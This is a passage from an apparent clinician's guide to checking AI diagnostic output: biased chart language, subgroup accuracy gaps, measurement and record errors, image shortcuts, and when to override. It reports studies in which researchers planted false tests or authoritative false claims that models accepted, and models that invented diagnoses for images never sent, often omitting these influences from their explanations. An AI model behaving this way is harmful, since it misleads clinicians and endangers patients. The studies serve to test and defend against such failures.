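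A single such sentence was enough to shift the models' decisions, usually towards less intensive care, and more sentences shifted them further. Phrases that cast doubt on the patient's account worsened treatment decisions the most. The effect was far larger than that of the patient's name, age, sex or race. The scoring assumed that the most comprehensive treatment was best, which isn't always true, but it is hard to see why the word "insisting" should affect treatment in either direction.

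Letting the models reason for longer helped somewhat. Prompting them to rewrite the note in neutral language first helped less, perhaps because they missed the loaded phrases. A doctor who wants a neutral version should therefore edit the note themselves.

This kind of language is more common in some patients' charts than in others. *Application of CARE-SD text classifier tools* (2025) examined the charts of 11,630 US hospital patients. Charts of patients with government insurance contained 2.46 times as many stigmatizing labels as those of privately insured patients, and charts of patients with no insurance contained 4.94 times as many expressions of doubt. Staff can also copy these terms from one note to the next, according to *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models*. A tool that reads the whole record may therefore treat uninsured patients differently even if it isn't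 given their insurance status.

### Testing whether a label changed the answer

Doctors can test for an effect of this kind by running the case again without the label. Suppose a 52-year-old man has a sudden severe headache, the record calls him homeless, and the model suggests painkillers and rest. The doctor would:

1. Copy the case and remove the word "homeless", along with indirect signs of it such as a shelter's address. Any fact that bears on the illness, such as a recent fall, stays in.
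2. Make another copy that says he owns his home, because adding or removing any words can change an answer.
3. Run each version several times, using a new chat each time.
4. Count how many runs of each version recommend the step that matters, here a brain scan today.

The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Version | Runs that recommend a scan today |
|---|---|
| Original: homeless | 1 of 5 |
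| Label removed | 5 of 5 |
| Owns his home | 5 of 5 |

If the label made no difference, a gap as wide as that between the first two rows would turn up only about 5% of the time, so the doctor has good reason to suspect the label. But a gap between 2 of 5 and 4 of 5 would turn up by chance about half the time, so five runs can reveal only a large effect. To find smaller effects, a hospital has to run many cases. If it tests names, it should use several for each group. Young and Matthews found that one model seemed to rate minority patients' pain slightly higher than white men's, apparently because it gave low ratings to a single name, Greg Baker.

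Counting recommendations is better than counting how often two versions of a case get different answers. If a model recommends a scan in half of its runs, two runs of the identical case will disagree 50% of the time. If removing the label raises the recommendation rate to 60%, a run with the label and a run without it will still disagree 50% of the time (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6), so the count of disagreements doesn't show the label's effect. Bellibatlu and colleagues conclude that a low rate of changed answers doesn't prove fairness.

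A changed answer also doesn't show which version is right. In Wong's experiment, the uninsured patients got the better advice. The man with the headache needs a scan because a sudden severe headache can mean bleeding around the brain, and the doctor should be able to justify the scan from the symptoms alone. If the answer stays the same, the model may still be wrong in every version, or may be influenced by something the doctor forgot to remove.

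### When the clinician has the same bias

The person checking the output may have the same biases as the model. *Demographic Factors Associated with Triage Acuity, Admission and Length of Stay* (2025) summarizes research in which Black patients in emergency departments received lower triage scores, less thorough investigations and longer waits than white patients. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) cites a registry of 598,911 heart attack admissions, in which women received less aggressive tests and treatment than men of the same race. In an emergency department study that Young and Matthews cite, 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid, although their pain scores were similar.

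If the model and the doctor both underrate a woman's chest pain, no discrepancy appears. Lopez and colleagues showed that models often repeat the opinions doctors give them, so a biased doctor may also pass the bias to the model. Huang and colleagues point out that judgmental notes sway human readers as well. One doctor's remark that a patient "claims" to be in pain could therefore influence the model, the next doctor, and that doctor's judgment of the model's answer.

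Bias can also lead a doctor to reject good advice. If current models rate pain evenly, as Young and Matthews' results suggest, a model may recommend stronger pain relief for a patient whom the doctor suspects of exaggerating. Before rejecting that advice, the doctor should be able to point to a finding, such as a dangerous interaction with another medicine, rather than to how often the patient comes in.

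Doctors can run a version of the label test on themselves by asking whether they would accept the same plan for a patient with the same findings but a different background. But people are poor judges of their own prejudices, so it is probably more reliable to describe the case to a colleague without the label and ask what they would do. The experiments above tested models working alone, so it is unknown how often either method would change a doctor's mind.

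## Checking for underrepresented groups and faulty data

A model can process data from patients of every background in the same way and still be less accurate for some groups. Its developers may have had too few patients from those groups to train or test it on, a problem called underrepresentation. A device may also have measured the patient inaccurately, or the patient's record may be wrong, incomplete or misleading. Clinicians can spot some of these problems at the bedside, but only the hospital or the vendor can find the rest.

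| Problem | What a clinician can see | What only the hospital or vendor can know |
|---|---|---|
| Too few similar patients in the data | The patient is pregnant, very old or otherwise unlike the patients the tool's documents describe | How many such patients the data contained, and how well the tool did on them |
| Measurements that are less accurate for some groups | A reading doesn't fit how ill the patient looks | Whether the tool learned from the same skewed readings |
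| Wrong, missing or misleading records | The patient doesn't recognize part of the history, or nobody did a test that the output relies on | Whether the software mixed up two patients, failed to send a scan or learned to rely on an irrelevant cue |

### How an average hides a gap

Suppose a vendor reports a sensitivity of 90%. In its test, 95% of the sick patients came from one group, and the tool caught 91% of them. The other 5% came from a smaller group, and the tool caught only 71% of those. Overall sensitivity is 0.95 × 91% + 0.05 × 71% = 90%, so the vendor's figure is correct, but it doesn't show the gap between the groups. If the tool had missed every sick patient in the smaller group, its overall sensitivity would still have been 86%.

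The gap matters most when the tool clears a patient. The table takes 1,000 patients from each group, 100 of whom have the disease, and assumes a specificity of 90% for both. (All these numbers are invented.)

| | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients the tool misses | 9 of 100 | 29 of 100 |
| Healthy patients the tool clears | 810 of 900 | 810 of 900 |
| Chance that a cleared patient has the disease | 9 ÷ 819 = 1.1% | 29 ÷ 839 = 3.5% |

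A doctor who used the published 90% would put the risk after a negative result at 1.2%. The risk for someone in the smaller group is nearly three times as high, which could change whether they are sent home or given a scan.

An average over many diseases can hide a gap in the same way. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, tested five openly available models that read both images and text. They asked 6,048 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, balanced by sex, age and finding. Two of the models missed the pneumothorax (air around the lung, which can make it collapse) in all 432 X-rays labelled as showing one, and their answers confidently described the lungs as fully expanded. Two others detected it in 38% and 67% of these images. A version of one failing model with ten times as many parameters detected it in only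 4%.

The two failing models were right on barely more than half of all the questions, so even their average scores would have put off a careful buyer. MedGemma, the most accurate model overall at 70%, better shows why an average isn't enough. It found 95% of the X-rays with atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) but also flagged 68% of those without it, and it missed most of the pneumothoraces. All five models are small by current standards, so a hospital shouldn't assume that the leading commercial ones have the same gaps. But the hospital still needs results for each important diagnosis as well as for each group of patients.

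### Chest X-rays and skin images

Researchers first documented these gaps in older image classifiers. *Hearsay* (Vohra, 2026) cites two of the founding studies. In 2021, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported that chest X-ray classifiers underdiagnosed patients from underserved groups. In 2022, Gichoya and colleagues showed that models could recover patients' self-reported race from medical images when human readers could only guess. A model may therefore still use a patient's race even if it is deleted from the record.

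Newer models that combine images and text have the same problem. *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2024) compared such models with board-certified radiologists and found differences in underdiagnosis by sex, age and race.

In dermatology, early image collections consisted mostly of light skin, and researchers later built test sets such as Fitzpatrick17k and DDI that record skin tone. The shortage of darker skin images still affects generative models. SkinGPT-4's training images mostly showed lighter skin, and *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases in Clinical Dermatology* (2025) found that the model performed worse on darker tones. A later model, SkinGPT-R1, was designed to be fair across skin tones. *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025) describes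 its worst-group result on Fitzpatrick17k, 41.4%, as "robust". That may be better than its rivals' results, but it is too low for a dermatologist to rely on.

A small gap between groups can also be misleading, because a model can perform equally badly for everyone. In *FairLLaVA* (2026), the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B had the smallest differences by race and age in chest X-ray report quality, but its overall quality score was less than half that of the best model.

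Training text can overrepresent a group as well as underrepresent it. According to Scimex's *New AI models still reproduce racial and gender stereotypes in medicine*, the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 overrepresented Black patients in conditions such as sarcoidosis (an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs) and lupus. The median error was 44% for o3-mini and 31% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 15% for the older GPT-4. A model with that association might be slow to suggest sarcoidosis for a white patient, though this result isn't direct evidence of that.

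### What to ask the vendor for

A clinician or hospital can ask for:

- the number of patients from each group in the test, and how many of them had the disease
- sensitivity and specificity for each group, with confidence intervals
- the same figures for each dangerous diagnosis
- results from this hospital, or from one with similar patients and equipment

The confidence intervals matter because small groups give vague answers.

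| Sick patients from the group | Caught by the tool | 95% confidence interval for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 35% to 93% |
| 100 | 71 | 61% to 80% |

A vendor's report of "no significant difference" between groups is reassuring only if the smaller group was large enough to reveal one. If that group had 10 patients, the vendor could truthfully report no significant difference from the larger group's 91%, even though the gap would be plain with 100 patients.

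Vendors often have little data on subgroups to share. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) searched for trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorized by December 5, 2025. They could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial. Nine of those 34 trials reported a subgroup analysis, of which three covered race or ethnicity and none covered language. Nearly all the trials excluded children, and 42% of the cardiovascular ones excluded pregnant women, although an emergency department may use the same tools on both groups.

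The review probably understates how much testing developers do, because most of them test on stored images and past records, which doesn't require a registered trial. But public reporting of that work is also limited. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices cleared up to 2023 and found that demographic details were reported for 4.5% of them and some assessment of bias for 8.7%. Where a sample size was available, the median was 300. A group that made up 5% of such a sample would have 15 people, and if one in ten had the disease, the tool's sensitivity for that group would be estimated from one or two patients.

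General-purpose chatbots usually aren't on the FDA's list at all, so a doctor who uses one may have even less to go on.

A hospital can partly check a tool's accuracy for underrepresented groups itself by running the tool on past patients with confirmed diagnoses and counting the diagnoses it misses in each group. This takes staff time and enough cases. A hospital that sees five pregnant women with lung clots a year would need 20 years to collect 100, so it would have to pool its cases with other hospitals. The hospital would also have to repeat the test when the vendor changes the model.

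### Measurements that are less accurate for some groups

Adding data from more patients won't fix a tool if the measurements are inaccurate. A pulse oximeter, the clip that shines light through a fingertip to estimate the oxygen in the blood, tends to read too high in people with darker skin. Suppose the breathless woman with the swollen calf has dark skin, and the oximeter shows 94% when the true figure is 88%. The model uses the recorded 94%, so it underestimates how serious her breathing problem is.

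None of the checks on the model's text would catch this, because the number matches the record, the reasoning may be sound, and a second model would start from the same 94%. The doctor has to notice that she is breathing fast or seems confused, and measure her oxygen directly with a blood sample from an artery. Only the hospital or vendor can find out whether the tool learned from readings like hers. If the developers tested it against oximeter readings instead of blood samples, it could look equally accurate for everyone.

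A score can also go wrong because it measures something other than illness. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues studied a risk score that health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

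Suppose two women have the same diabetes and kidney disease, but one had $12,000 of care last year and the other had only $7,000 because she couldn't get appointments. A cost-based score ranks the second woman lower, so she misses out on help that might have got her those appointments. The score may have predicted both women's costs perfectly, so testing its accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem.

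It is therefore useful to ask a vendor exactly what the tool predicts. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, includes this score among the cases that show how unclear it can be who must find and correct such a fault. At the bedside, a doctor can at least avoid reading a thin record as a sign of good health, because a patient with no hospital visits in two years may have been well or may have had no way of getting there.

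### Copied notes, other people's results and missing tests

Errors in a record can seem more certain as staff copy them. Suppose a doctor once wrote "possible asthma" in the woman's notes. The next doctor shortened it to "asthma", and a third wrote "known asthmatic". An AI tool that reads the record might then attribute her breathlessness to asthma. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) describes this kind of copying as a way misleading information can reach a model. To check, the doctor finds the first entry and looks for a breathing test that supports the diagnosis. If there isn't one, asthma is still only a possibility.

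AI tools now write some of the notes that other AI tools read. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) had one model add an unsupported diagnosis, worded as an open possibility, to real hospital records and another model summarize them. Their main summarizing model repeated the diagnosis in 25% of cases when it often occurs with the patient's main illness, and in 16% when it rarely does. Standard measures of summary quality didn't detect the change.

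The summaries almost always kept the diagnosis as a possibility, and at most 0.6% of them turned it into a confirmed one. This is somewhat reassuring, but the experiment covered only one round of copying, and a diagnosis recorded as "possible" can become "known" over several. A clinician reviewed 24 of the added diagnoses and considered 14 truly unsupported. Seven of those reached the summary, and the clinician thought five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or change the patient's care.

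Liu and colleagues also found that adding AI-written summaries to a record made later summaries slightly worse, while adding the same amount of copied human text made little difference. The study used open models and records that predate LLMs, so the rates in today's hospitals could be higher or lower.

Another patient's data is harder to spot because it may look normal. Staff can mislabel a blood tube or open the wrong chart, and software can merge the records of two people with the same name. The doctor can check the name and date of birth on any result the decision depends on, and read the main facts back to the patient. Asking whether the patient had their gallbladder out in 2019 takes a few seconds, and if they look puzzled, the doctor has good reason to stop and check. If the patient can't answer, a relative or the previous hospital may be able to. Only the hospital can find out whether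 its software has mixed up other patients' records too.

A model may treat a missing test as a normal result. If nobody measured a patient's D-dimer, the missing result shouldn't lower the estimated probability of a clot. People who struggle to get appointments have fewer tests, so a tool that relies on past results has less data about them. The doctor can list the results that the diagnosis depends on and confirm that each one exists, belongs to this patient and is recent enough to be relevant.

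A missing scan can be worse than a missing blood test because models readily describe images they never received. Vohra asked GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to diagnose chest X-rays, brain scans and skin moles without attaching any images. The models invented a diagnosis in 18% of about 11,700 replies, according to *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026). Gemini almost always declined to give a diagnosis. The invented diagnoses varied with the patient. GPT-5.4 named sarcoidosis in 77% of replies about a 32-year-old Black man's chest X-ray, but its most common answer for a white man of the same age was a pneumothorax.

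Sarcoidosis is more common in Black Americans, so the model may have used a true statistic rather than a prejudice, but it had no image to diagnose from. Vohra's prompt made the mistake more likely by stating that an image was attached.

Claude's replies about a 65-year-old white man's mole, given without an image, are the most worrying for a hospital. Claude entered melanoma in the diagnosis field in 94 of 100 replies, and in 62 of those its explanation acknowledged that the image was missing. A hospital system that displayed only the diagnosis field would show "melanoma" and omit the warning. When Vohra changed "skin mole" to "skin lesion", Claude declined every time, so passing a test with one wording proves little. Clinicians should confirm that the image reached the tool, and the hospital should test what its software displays when the image is missing.

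### Drains, ink and scanners

An image can also contain a data artifact, a feature that comes from how staff collected or recorded the data rather than from the patient's illness. If the artifact often appears alongside a disease, a model can learn to detect the artifact instead of the disease.

Chest drains are the best-known example. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax by draining the air through a tube in the chest, and X-rays taken afterwards may still carry the label "pneumothorax". Oakden-Rayner pointed this out in 2020 for ChestX-ray14, a large public collection that many developers use. Kale and Bajwa ran two models on 150 of its pneumothorax X-rays, and each model flagged a drain in just over half.

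Suppose a model is tested on 100 such X-rays, half of them with drains. It detects 48 of the 50 with a drain and 20 of the 50 without. Its sensitivity is 68% overall but only 40% for untreated patients, the ones who need the diagnosis.

Scanners can mislead a model in a similar way. Staff use portable X-ray machines for patients who are too ill to leave their beds, so a model can learn to associate the look of a portable image with serious illness. It may then overestimate the illness of a fairly well patient who was X-rayed in bed, and it may do worse at a hospital that uses its machines differently.

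*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) found that a model was more likely to judge a skin lesion malignant when the photograph had features resembling tattoos or purple spots. The researchers confirmed this by adding blue and purple marks to images of plain skin. Doctors often draw on the skin around a suspicious mole before removing it, which may explain the association. As a precaution, clinicians can take the photograph before marking the skin.

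The clinician can also ask the model where the abnormality is and look there, because a correct diagnosis doesn't prove that the model found the abnormality. In *DrVD-Bench* (2025), OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were 52% and 71% accurate at diagnosing CT scans, but only 19% and 16% accurate at detecting that researchers had erased the diseased area, which was worse than guessing. Both models are now old, but in a newer test, reported in *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026), a dermatology model still gave a generic explanation for skin cancer after researchers had covered the lesion.

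A hospital or vendor can cover the abnormality in an image to see whether the AI's answer changes, or compare its results on images with and without drains and from different scanners. A doctor can't run these tests between patients.

### What happens when researchers plant a false detail

Several experiments have measured how often LLMs treat false details in a patient's record as real. *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) tested six LLMs on 300 invented cases, which physicians had checked. Each case contained one made-up test, sign or illness, and the researchers counted how often each model elaborated on it as if it were real. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* gives the example of "serum neurostatin", a blood test that doesn't exist. A follow-up study, *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar,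 Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), repeated the experiment with GPT-5. Both studies also tested a prompt designed to reduce the errors.

| Model | Accepted the false detail | With the cautionary prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average of six models | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 7.67% |

GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o without the caution and apparently much better with it. This suggests that GPT-5 could often detect the fake detail but didn't flag it unless prompted. According to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, the caution in the first study reminded the model that some of the information might be inaccurate. A doctor could write: "Some of these details may be wrong. List any that you don't recognize or that conflict with the rest." This takes little effort, but it might also make a model wrongly flag a real but unusual finding, so a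 hospital that builds it into a tool should test it on accurate records too.

The caution will probably help less with ordinary record errors. A model can identify that "serum neurostatin" isn't a real test, but it can't detect that a plausible potassium result belongs to another patient.

*MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tests more believable falsehoods by adding a false claim that supports a wrong answer to multiple-choice medical questions. Adding one such claim cut the average accuracy of 11 model configurations from 71.1% to 38.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed 65% of its originally correct answers and GPT-5.4 changed 36%, although the two had been about equally accurate without the claims. Claims that seemed to come from an authoritative source, such as a guideline or discharge note, reduced accuracy the most.

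Exam questions may exaggerate the problem, because anyone taking an exam expects the information in a question to be true. Zhou and colleagues also found that average accuracy recovered to 70.5% when they gave the model a true statement supporting the right answer alongside false ones supporting the others. So if a doctor doubts an entry in the record, it makes sense to also give the model the evidence against that entry.

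Linzmayer and Elhadad used the same questions to compare the effects of a false claim and a bare statement that the wrong answer was correct. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong answer 21% of the time after the false claim and 49% after the bare statement. An unexplained "known asthmatic" in a discharge letter could therefore have more influence than a false test result. A bare statement raised the rate of choosing the wrong answer by 71 percentage points when it seemed to come from an authority but by only 4 when it came from the patient. If models also discount patients who are right, a woman who insists she has never had asthma may not change the model's answer.

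Reading the output often won't reveal any of this. On a subset of the questions, GPT-5.4's answers left out the bare statement 87% of the time and the false claim 52% of the time. So the doctor has to find the error in the record and rerun the case without it.

### When nobody has tested the tool on similar patients

Often the doctor will find no results on how well the tool works for patients like this one. Its accuracy for them is then unknown, which doesn't mean it is poor. The doctor can start by considering whether there is a reason the patient's group would affect the tool's accuracy. Skin tone matters a great deal for a photograph of a rash and probably very little for a typed question about a sprained ankle. Language matters if the tool relies on the patient's own words.

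Discounting the AI's output for any group without performance results would be cautious, but it may deny those patients the tool's benefit. If the tool helps doctors find clots, a hospital that ignores it for minority patients leaves them relying on the doctor alone, who may also have less experience with patients like them. The hospital would then collect no evidence about how well the tool works for these patients, so the lack of results would persist.

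This is a strong objection to ignoring the output, but not to checking it more closely. A tool with a gap can still help if doctors use it to add possible diagnoses and not to rule them out. In the smaller group from the earlier example, the tool catches 71% of sick patients. Suppose the disease is a clot and doctors working alone would catch 80 of 100.

| How doctors use the tool | Clots caught, of 100 |
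|---|---|
| They don't use it | 80 |
| They also scan anyone it flags | 94 |
| They cancel the scan for anyone it clears | 57 |

The tool flags about 14 of the 20 clots that the doctors miss (0.71 × 20), but if they cancel scans when it doesn't flag a clot, they miss about 23 of the 80 clots they would have caught (0.29 × 80). These estimates assume that the tool's mistakes are unrelated to the doctors'. If both tend to miss clots in the same patients, the tool would flag fewer of the clots that the doctors miss, but it would also lead them to cancel fewer scans that would have found a clot.

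Until results exist, a sensible rule is that the tool's output may prompt a test for such a patient but can't be the reason for skipping one. At a specificity of 90%, though, the tool would also flag 90 of the 900 patients without a clot, and some of them would have an unnecessary scan. If only minority patients have these extra scans, the rule itself creates an inequality. The doctor should therefore still judge each flag against the patient's findings, and the hospital should treat the rule as temporary while it tests the tool.

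If that test shows the tool is worse for a group, the hospital can restrict its use for those patients or set a different threshold for them. A doctor who notices the same kind of miss in several similar patients should report it, because a single ward treats too few such patients to show whether the misses are a pattern or chance.

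## Deciding whether to accept, investigate or override

After checking an output, a doctor can do four things with it. The examples again concern the breathless woman with the swollen calf.

| Decision | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The output passed the checks and fits the doctor's own opinion | The model puts a clot first and suggests a scan, and the doctor orders one |
| Accept in part | One part is sound and another isn't | The model is right about the clot but suggests a blood thinner despite last week's bleeding ulcer. The doctor keeps the diagnosis and rejects the drug |
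| Investigate | A fact that the doctor can get in time would settle the discrepancy | The model rules out a clot because of a normal D-dimer, and the doctor checks whether the blood sample was hers |
| Override | The doctor has a specific reason not to follow the output | The model suggests sending her home with antibiotics, but the doctor keeps her in and orders a scan |

The patient could get worse while the doctor investigates. If the missing information will take hours to arrive, the doctor has to guard against the more dangerous possibility in the meantime, at the very least by not sending the patient home.

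### Grounds for an override

A good reason for an override is a fact about the patient or the tool that a colleague could check.

| Ground | Example | What it justifies |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong input | The temperature came from last year's illness | Rejecting whatever depends on it, and running the case again with the right figure |
| A contraindication, meaning something that makes a treatment unsafe for this patient | A bleeding ulcer | Rejecting the drug, but not the diagnosis |
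| A finding the AI didn't have | The doctor examined the calf after typing the question | Giving the finding more weight than the AI's ranking |
| Use outside the tested population | The developer tested the tool only on adults, and the patient is six | Refusing to skip a test because of the output |

Some common reasons for overriding an AI diagnosis aren't enough on their own. A doctor who has never seen the disease that the model names should look it up, because the model may well cover rare diseases that the doctor doesn't know. Disliking the tool isn't evidence about this patient, and neither is a mistake it made last week, since a tool that is right 90% of the time will still make plenty of mistakes.

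A clinician's hunch that a patient looks sicker than expected from the numbers is reason enough to add a safe test, but a poor reason to cancel one that the AI recommended.

### Who is usually right when they disagree

Suppose the question is simply whether a patient has a clot. The AI is right 90% of the time, the doctor is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, which means that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely. For 1,000 patients:

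| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 720 | 180 |
| AI wrong | 80 | 20 |

The doctor and the AI disagree about 260 patients, and the AI is right about 180 of them, or 69%. A doctor with no other information should therefore lean towards the AI.

But the AI's accuracy for this kind of patient may be lower than its average. If it is only 70%, the AI alone is right about 140 patients and the doctor alone about 240, so the AI is right in 37% of the disagreements (140 ÷ 380). The doctor's accuracy matters as much. A specialist who is right 95% of the time on such cases would be right in about two-thirds of the disagreements, even with the AI at 90%.

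Few doctors know these figures for themselves, and their confidence is a poor substitute. The calculation is still useful because it shows how a reason to override affects the decision. If nobody tested the tool on pregnant women, its answer for a pregnant patient may still be right, but the doctor no longer has a reason to assume the 90% figure applies.

When there are several possible diagnoses, the AI and the doctor can disagree and both be wrong. If they disagreed on all 20 patients whom both got wrong, the AI would be right in 64% of the disagreements, the doctor in 29%, and neither in 7%.

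### When both rely on the same faulty record

In practice, a doctor's errors and an AI's are rarely independent. If the laboratory mixes up two blood samples, both receive a normal D-dimer result that belongs to another patient, and both may rule out a clot. AI can also introduce errors into the record. Fortune (2025) describes a British patient whose record contained false information from an AI tool, apparently because the practice hadn't dealt with the errors first. Clinicians and AI tools that later use such a record start from the same false information.

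Suppose faulty records raise the number of patients whom the clinician and the AI both misdiagnose from 20 to 60, while each is still right as often as before.

| | Independent errors | Some errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Only the AI is right | 180 | 140 |
| Only the doctor is right | 80 | 40 |
| Both are wrong | 20 | 60 |
| Chance that the AI is right when they disagree | 69% | 78% |
| Chance that both are wrong when they agree | 2.7% | 7.3% |

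When a doctor and an AI tend to make the same errors, their agreement is much less reassuring. If the AI makes fewer errors overall, it is also right in a larger share of their disagreements, because the shared errors account for more of its total than of the doctor's. That average doesn't apply when the doctor has just discovered that the D-dimer result the AI relied on belongs to another patient.

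In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, the best direct evidence on shared errors, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) compared five LLMs with physicians on 2,133 written cases. Physicians listed the right diagnosis about 51% of the time overall, but only 30% to 38% of the time when a given LLM had missed it. If physicians' errors were independent of the LLM's, these figures would have been the same. Hard cases are evidently hard for both, though physicians still correctly diagnosed about a third of the cases a model missed. The models tested, such as GPT-4, are now old, and newer ones probably miss fewer cases that a physician would get right.

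People also tend to count shared evidence twice. Suppose pneumonia and a clot seem equally likely until a cough makes pneumonia three times as likely as a clot. The odds are now 3 to 1, or 75%. If the AI then diagnoses pneumonia because of the same cough, a doctor who treats its diagnosis as new evidence of the same strength would raise the odds to 9 to 1, or 90%, despite having learned nothing new.

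When a doctor and an AI rely on the same evidence, the doctor may count it twice, an error economists call correlation neglect. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a mathematical model in which this error can make a person less accurate as the AI gets better, because a better AI supplies more evidence to count twice. If the person trusts the AI fully, this can happen once they already have more than half of the AI's evidence. A doctor can avoid the error by asking what the AI used that the doctor hadn't already considered. If the AI used nothing new, its agreement shouldn't add any confidence.

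### Separating belief from action

A lethal disease can be worth testing for even when it is probably absent, so to decide what to do, clinicians need to know more than which diagnosis is likelier. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) gives the standard method for making this decision.

Clots in the lung kill more than 30% of patients if untreated and fewer than 10% if treated, according to figures cited in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026). Treatment also causes bleeding, so it harms patients who have no clot without helping them. Suppose the benefit of treating a patient who has a clot is four times the harm of treating one who doesn't. Treatment is then worthwhile if the probability of a clot, *p*, is above 20%, because that is when 4*p* is greater than 1 − *p*.

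A scan changes the choice. Suppose it detects 95% of clots, clears 95% of patients without one, and does a fiftieth as much harm as needless treatment. (These numbers are also invented.) Pauker and Kassirer's method then gives two thresholds:

| Probability of a clot | Best step |
|---|---|
| Below 1.8% | Neither scan nor treat |
| 1.8% to 81% | Scan, and treat if the scan shows a clot |
| Above 81% | Treat without scanning |

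When the probability of a clot (*p*) is 1.8%, the benefit of treating the clots the scan finds (0.95 × 4*p*) equals the harm from false alarms (0.05 × (1 − *p*)) plus the harm from the scan itself (0.02). At 81%, the scan would miss enough clots to cancel out the benefit of preventing needless treatment.

If the model estimates that a woman has a 70% chance of pneumonia and a 10% chance of a clot, the doctor can believe both numbers and still order a scan. The override adds a test without changing the diagnosis. She gets antibiotics for the pneumonia, as the model suggested, and doesn't go home until someone has looked for a clot.

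The same is true when the AI is very probably right. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 breathless patients have a clot, and that the AI is 90% accurate and the doctor 80% accurate for both sick and healthy patients. The AI's result is "no clot" and the doctor's diagnosis is "clot" for 8 of the sick patients and 162 of the healthy ones. The AI is right about 95% of these patients, but the other 5% have a clot, which is well above 1.8%.

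Clinicians don't need to resolve a disagreement with the model when both estimates lead to the same decision. If the doctor puts the chance of a clot at 30% and the model puts it at 60%, the patient needs a scan either way. Testing thresholds also protect patients from unnecessary tests. If a model adds a frightening disease to every list of possible diagnoses, that alone is no reason to scan someone whose risk is 0.5%.

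A test is useful only if its result could move the patient across the treatment threshold. The National Academies give the example of an exercise test after which the probability of heart disease is 98% if the result is abnormal and 76% if it is normal, so many doctors would treat either way. If the chance of a clot is 10% before the scan, a positive result raises it to 68% and a negative one lowers it to 0.6%. The scan is much more useful than the exercise test because these results fall on opposite sides of the 20% threshold.

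The thresholds vary between patients. If the woman's ulcer made needless treatment four times as harmful, and the benefit of treating a clot stayed the same, the treatment threshold would rise from 20% to 50%. An AI can't take this into account if its input doesn't include the ulcer.

### How often radiologists override

In a rare study of overrides in ordinary care, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues followed 389 radiologists and 117,063 scans for lung clots at a large US health system, which introduced an AI image reader between 2019 and 2022. Radiologists agreed with the AI 97% of the time when it found no clot and 84% of the time when it flagged one.

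Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's flags in the first year and 12% in the second. They may have learned when the AI was right or started checking less carefully, but the study doesn't show which. Some still rejected half of the flags after years of use, while others accepted nearly all of them. Differences between patients seem unlikely to explain such a wide range, so at least some radiologists were probably overriding too often or too rarely.

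Repeat scans are only a weak check on whether an override was correct. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot after the AI found none, and the patient was scanned again within 30 days, both the radiologist and the AI found no clot in 54% of the repeat scans. The override may have been wrong in those cases, or treatment may have dissolved the clot.

Overriding an AI tool also takes more effort than accepting its output. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a specialist who judges a thyroid lump to be a harmless cyst while an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. Accepting the flag could lead to a needless biopsy. Rejecting it means writing a justification, reassuring the patient, and taking the blame if the tool was right. A tired doctor may order the biopsy just to avoid all this. If waiting is safe, a second specialist's opinion or a repeat scan may be better than immediately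 accepting or rejecting the flag.

### Who should have the final say

If an AI is right more often than doctors, letting doctors overrule it could make care worse. Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues make this argument in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (*JAMA*, 2026). They expect AI working alone to outperform doctors, with or without AI help, at tasks such as diagnosis and choosing tests, and think it could be ready for some of this work by 2030.

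The main evidence in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments in medicine and other fields. When people were better than the AI, people and AI together outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations.

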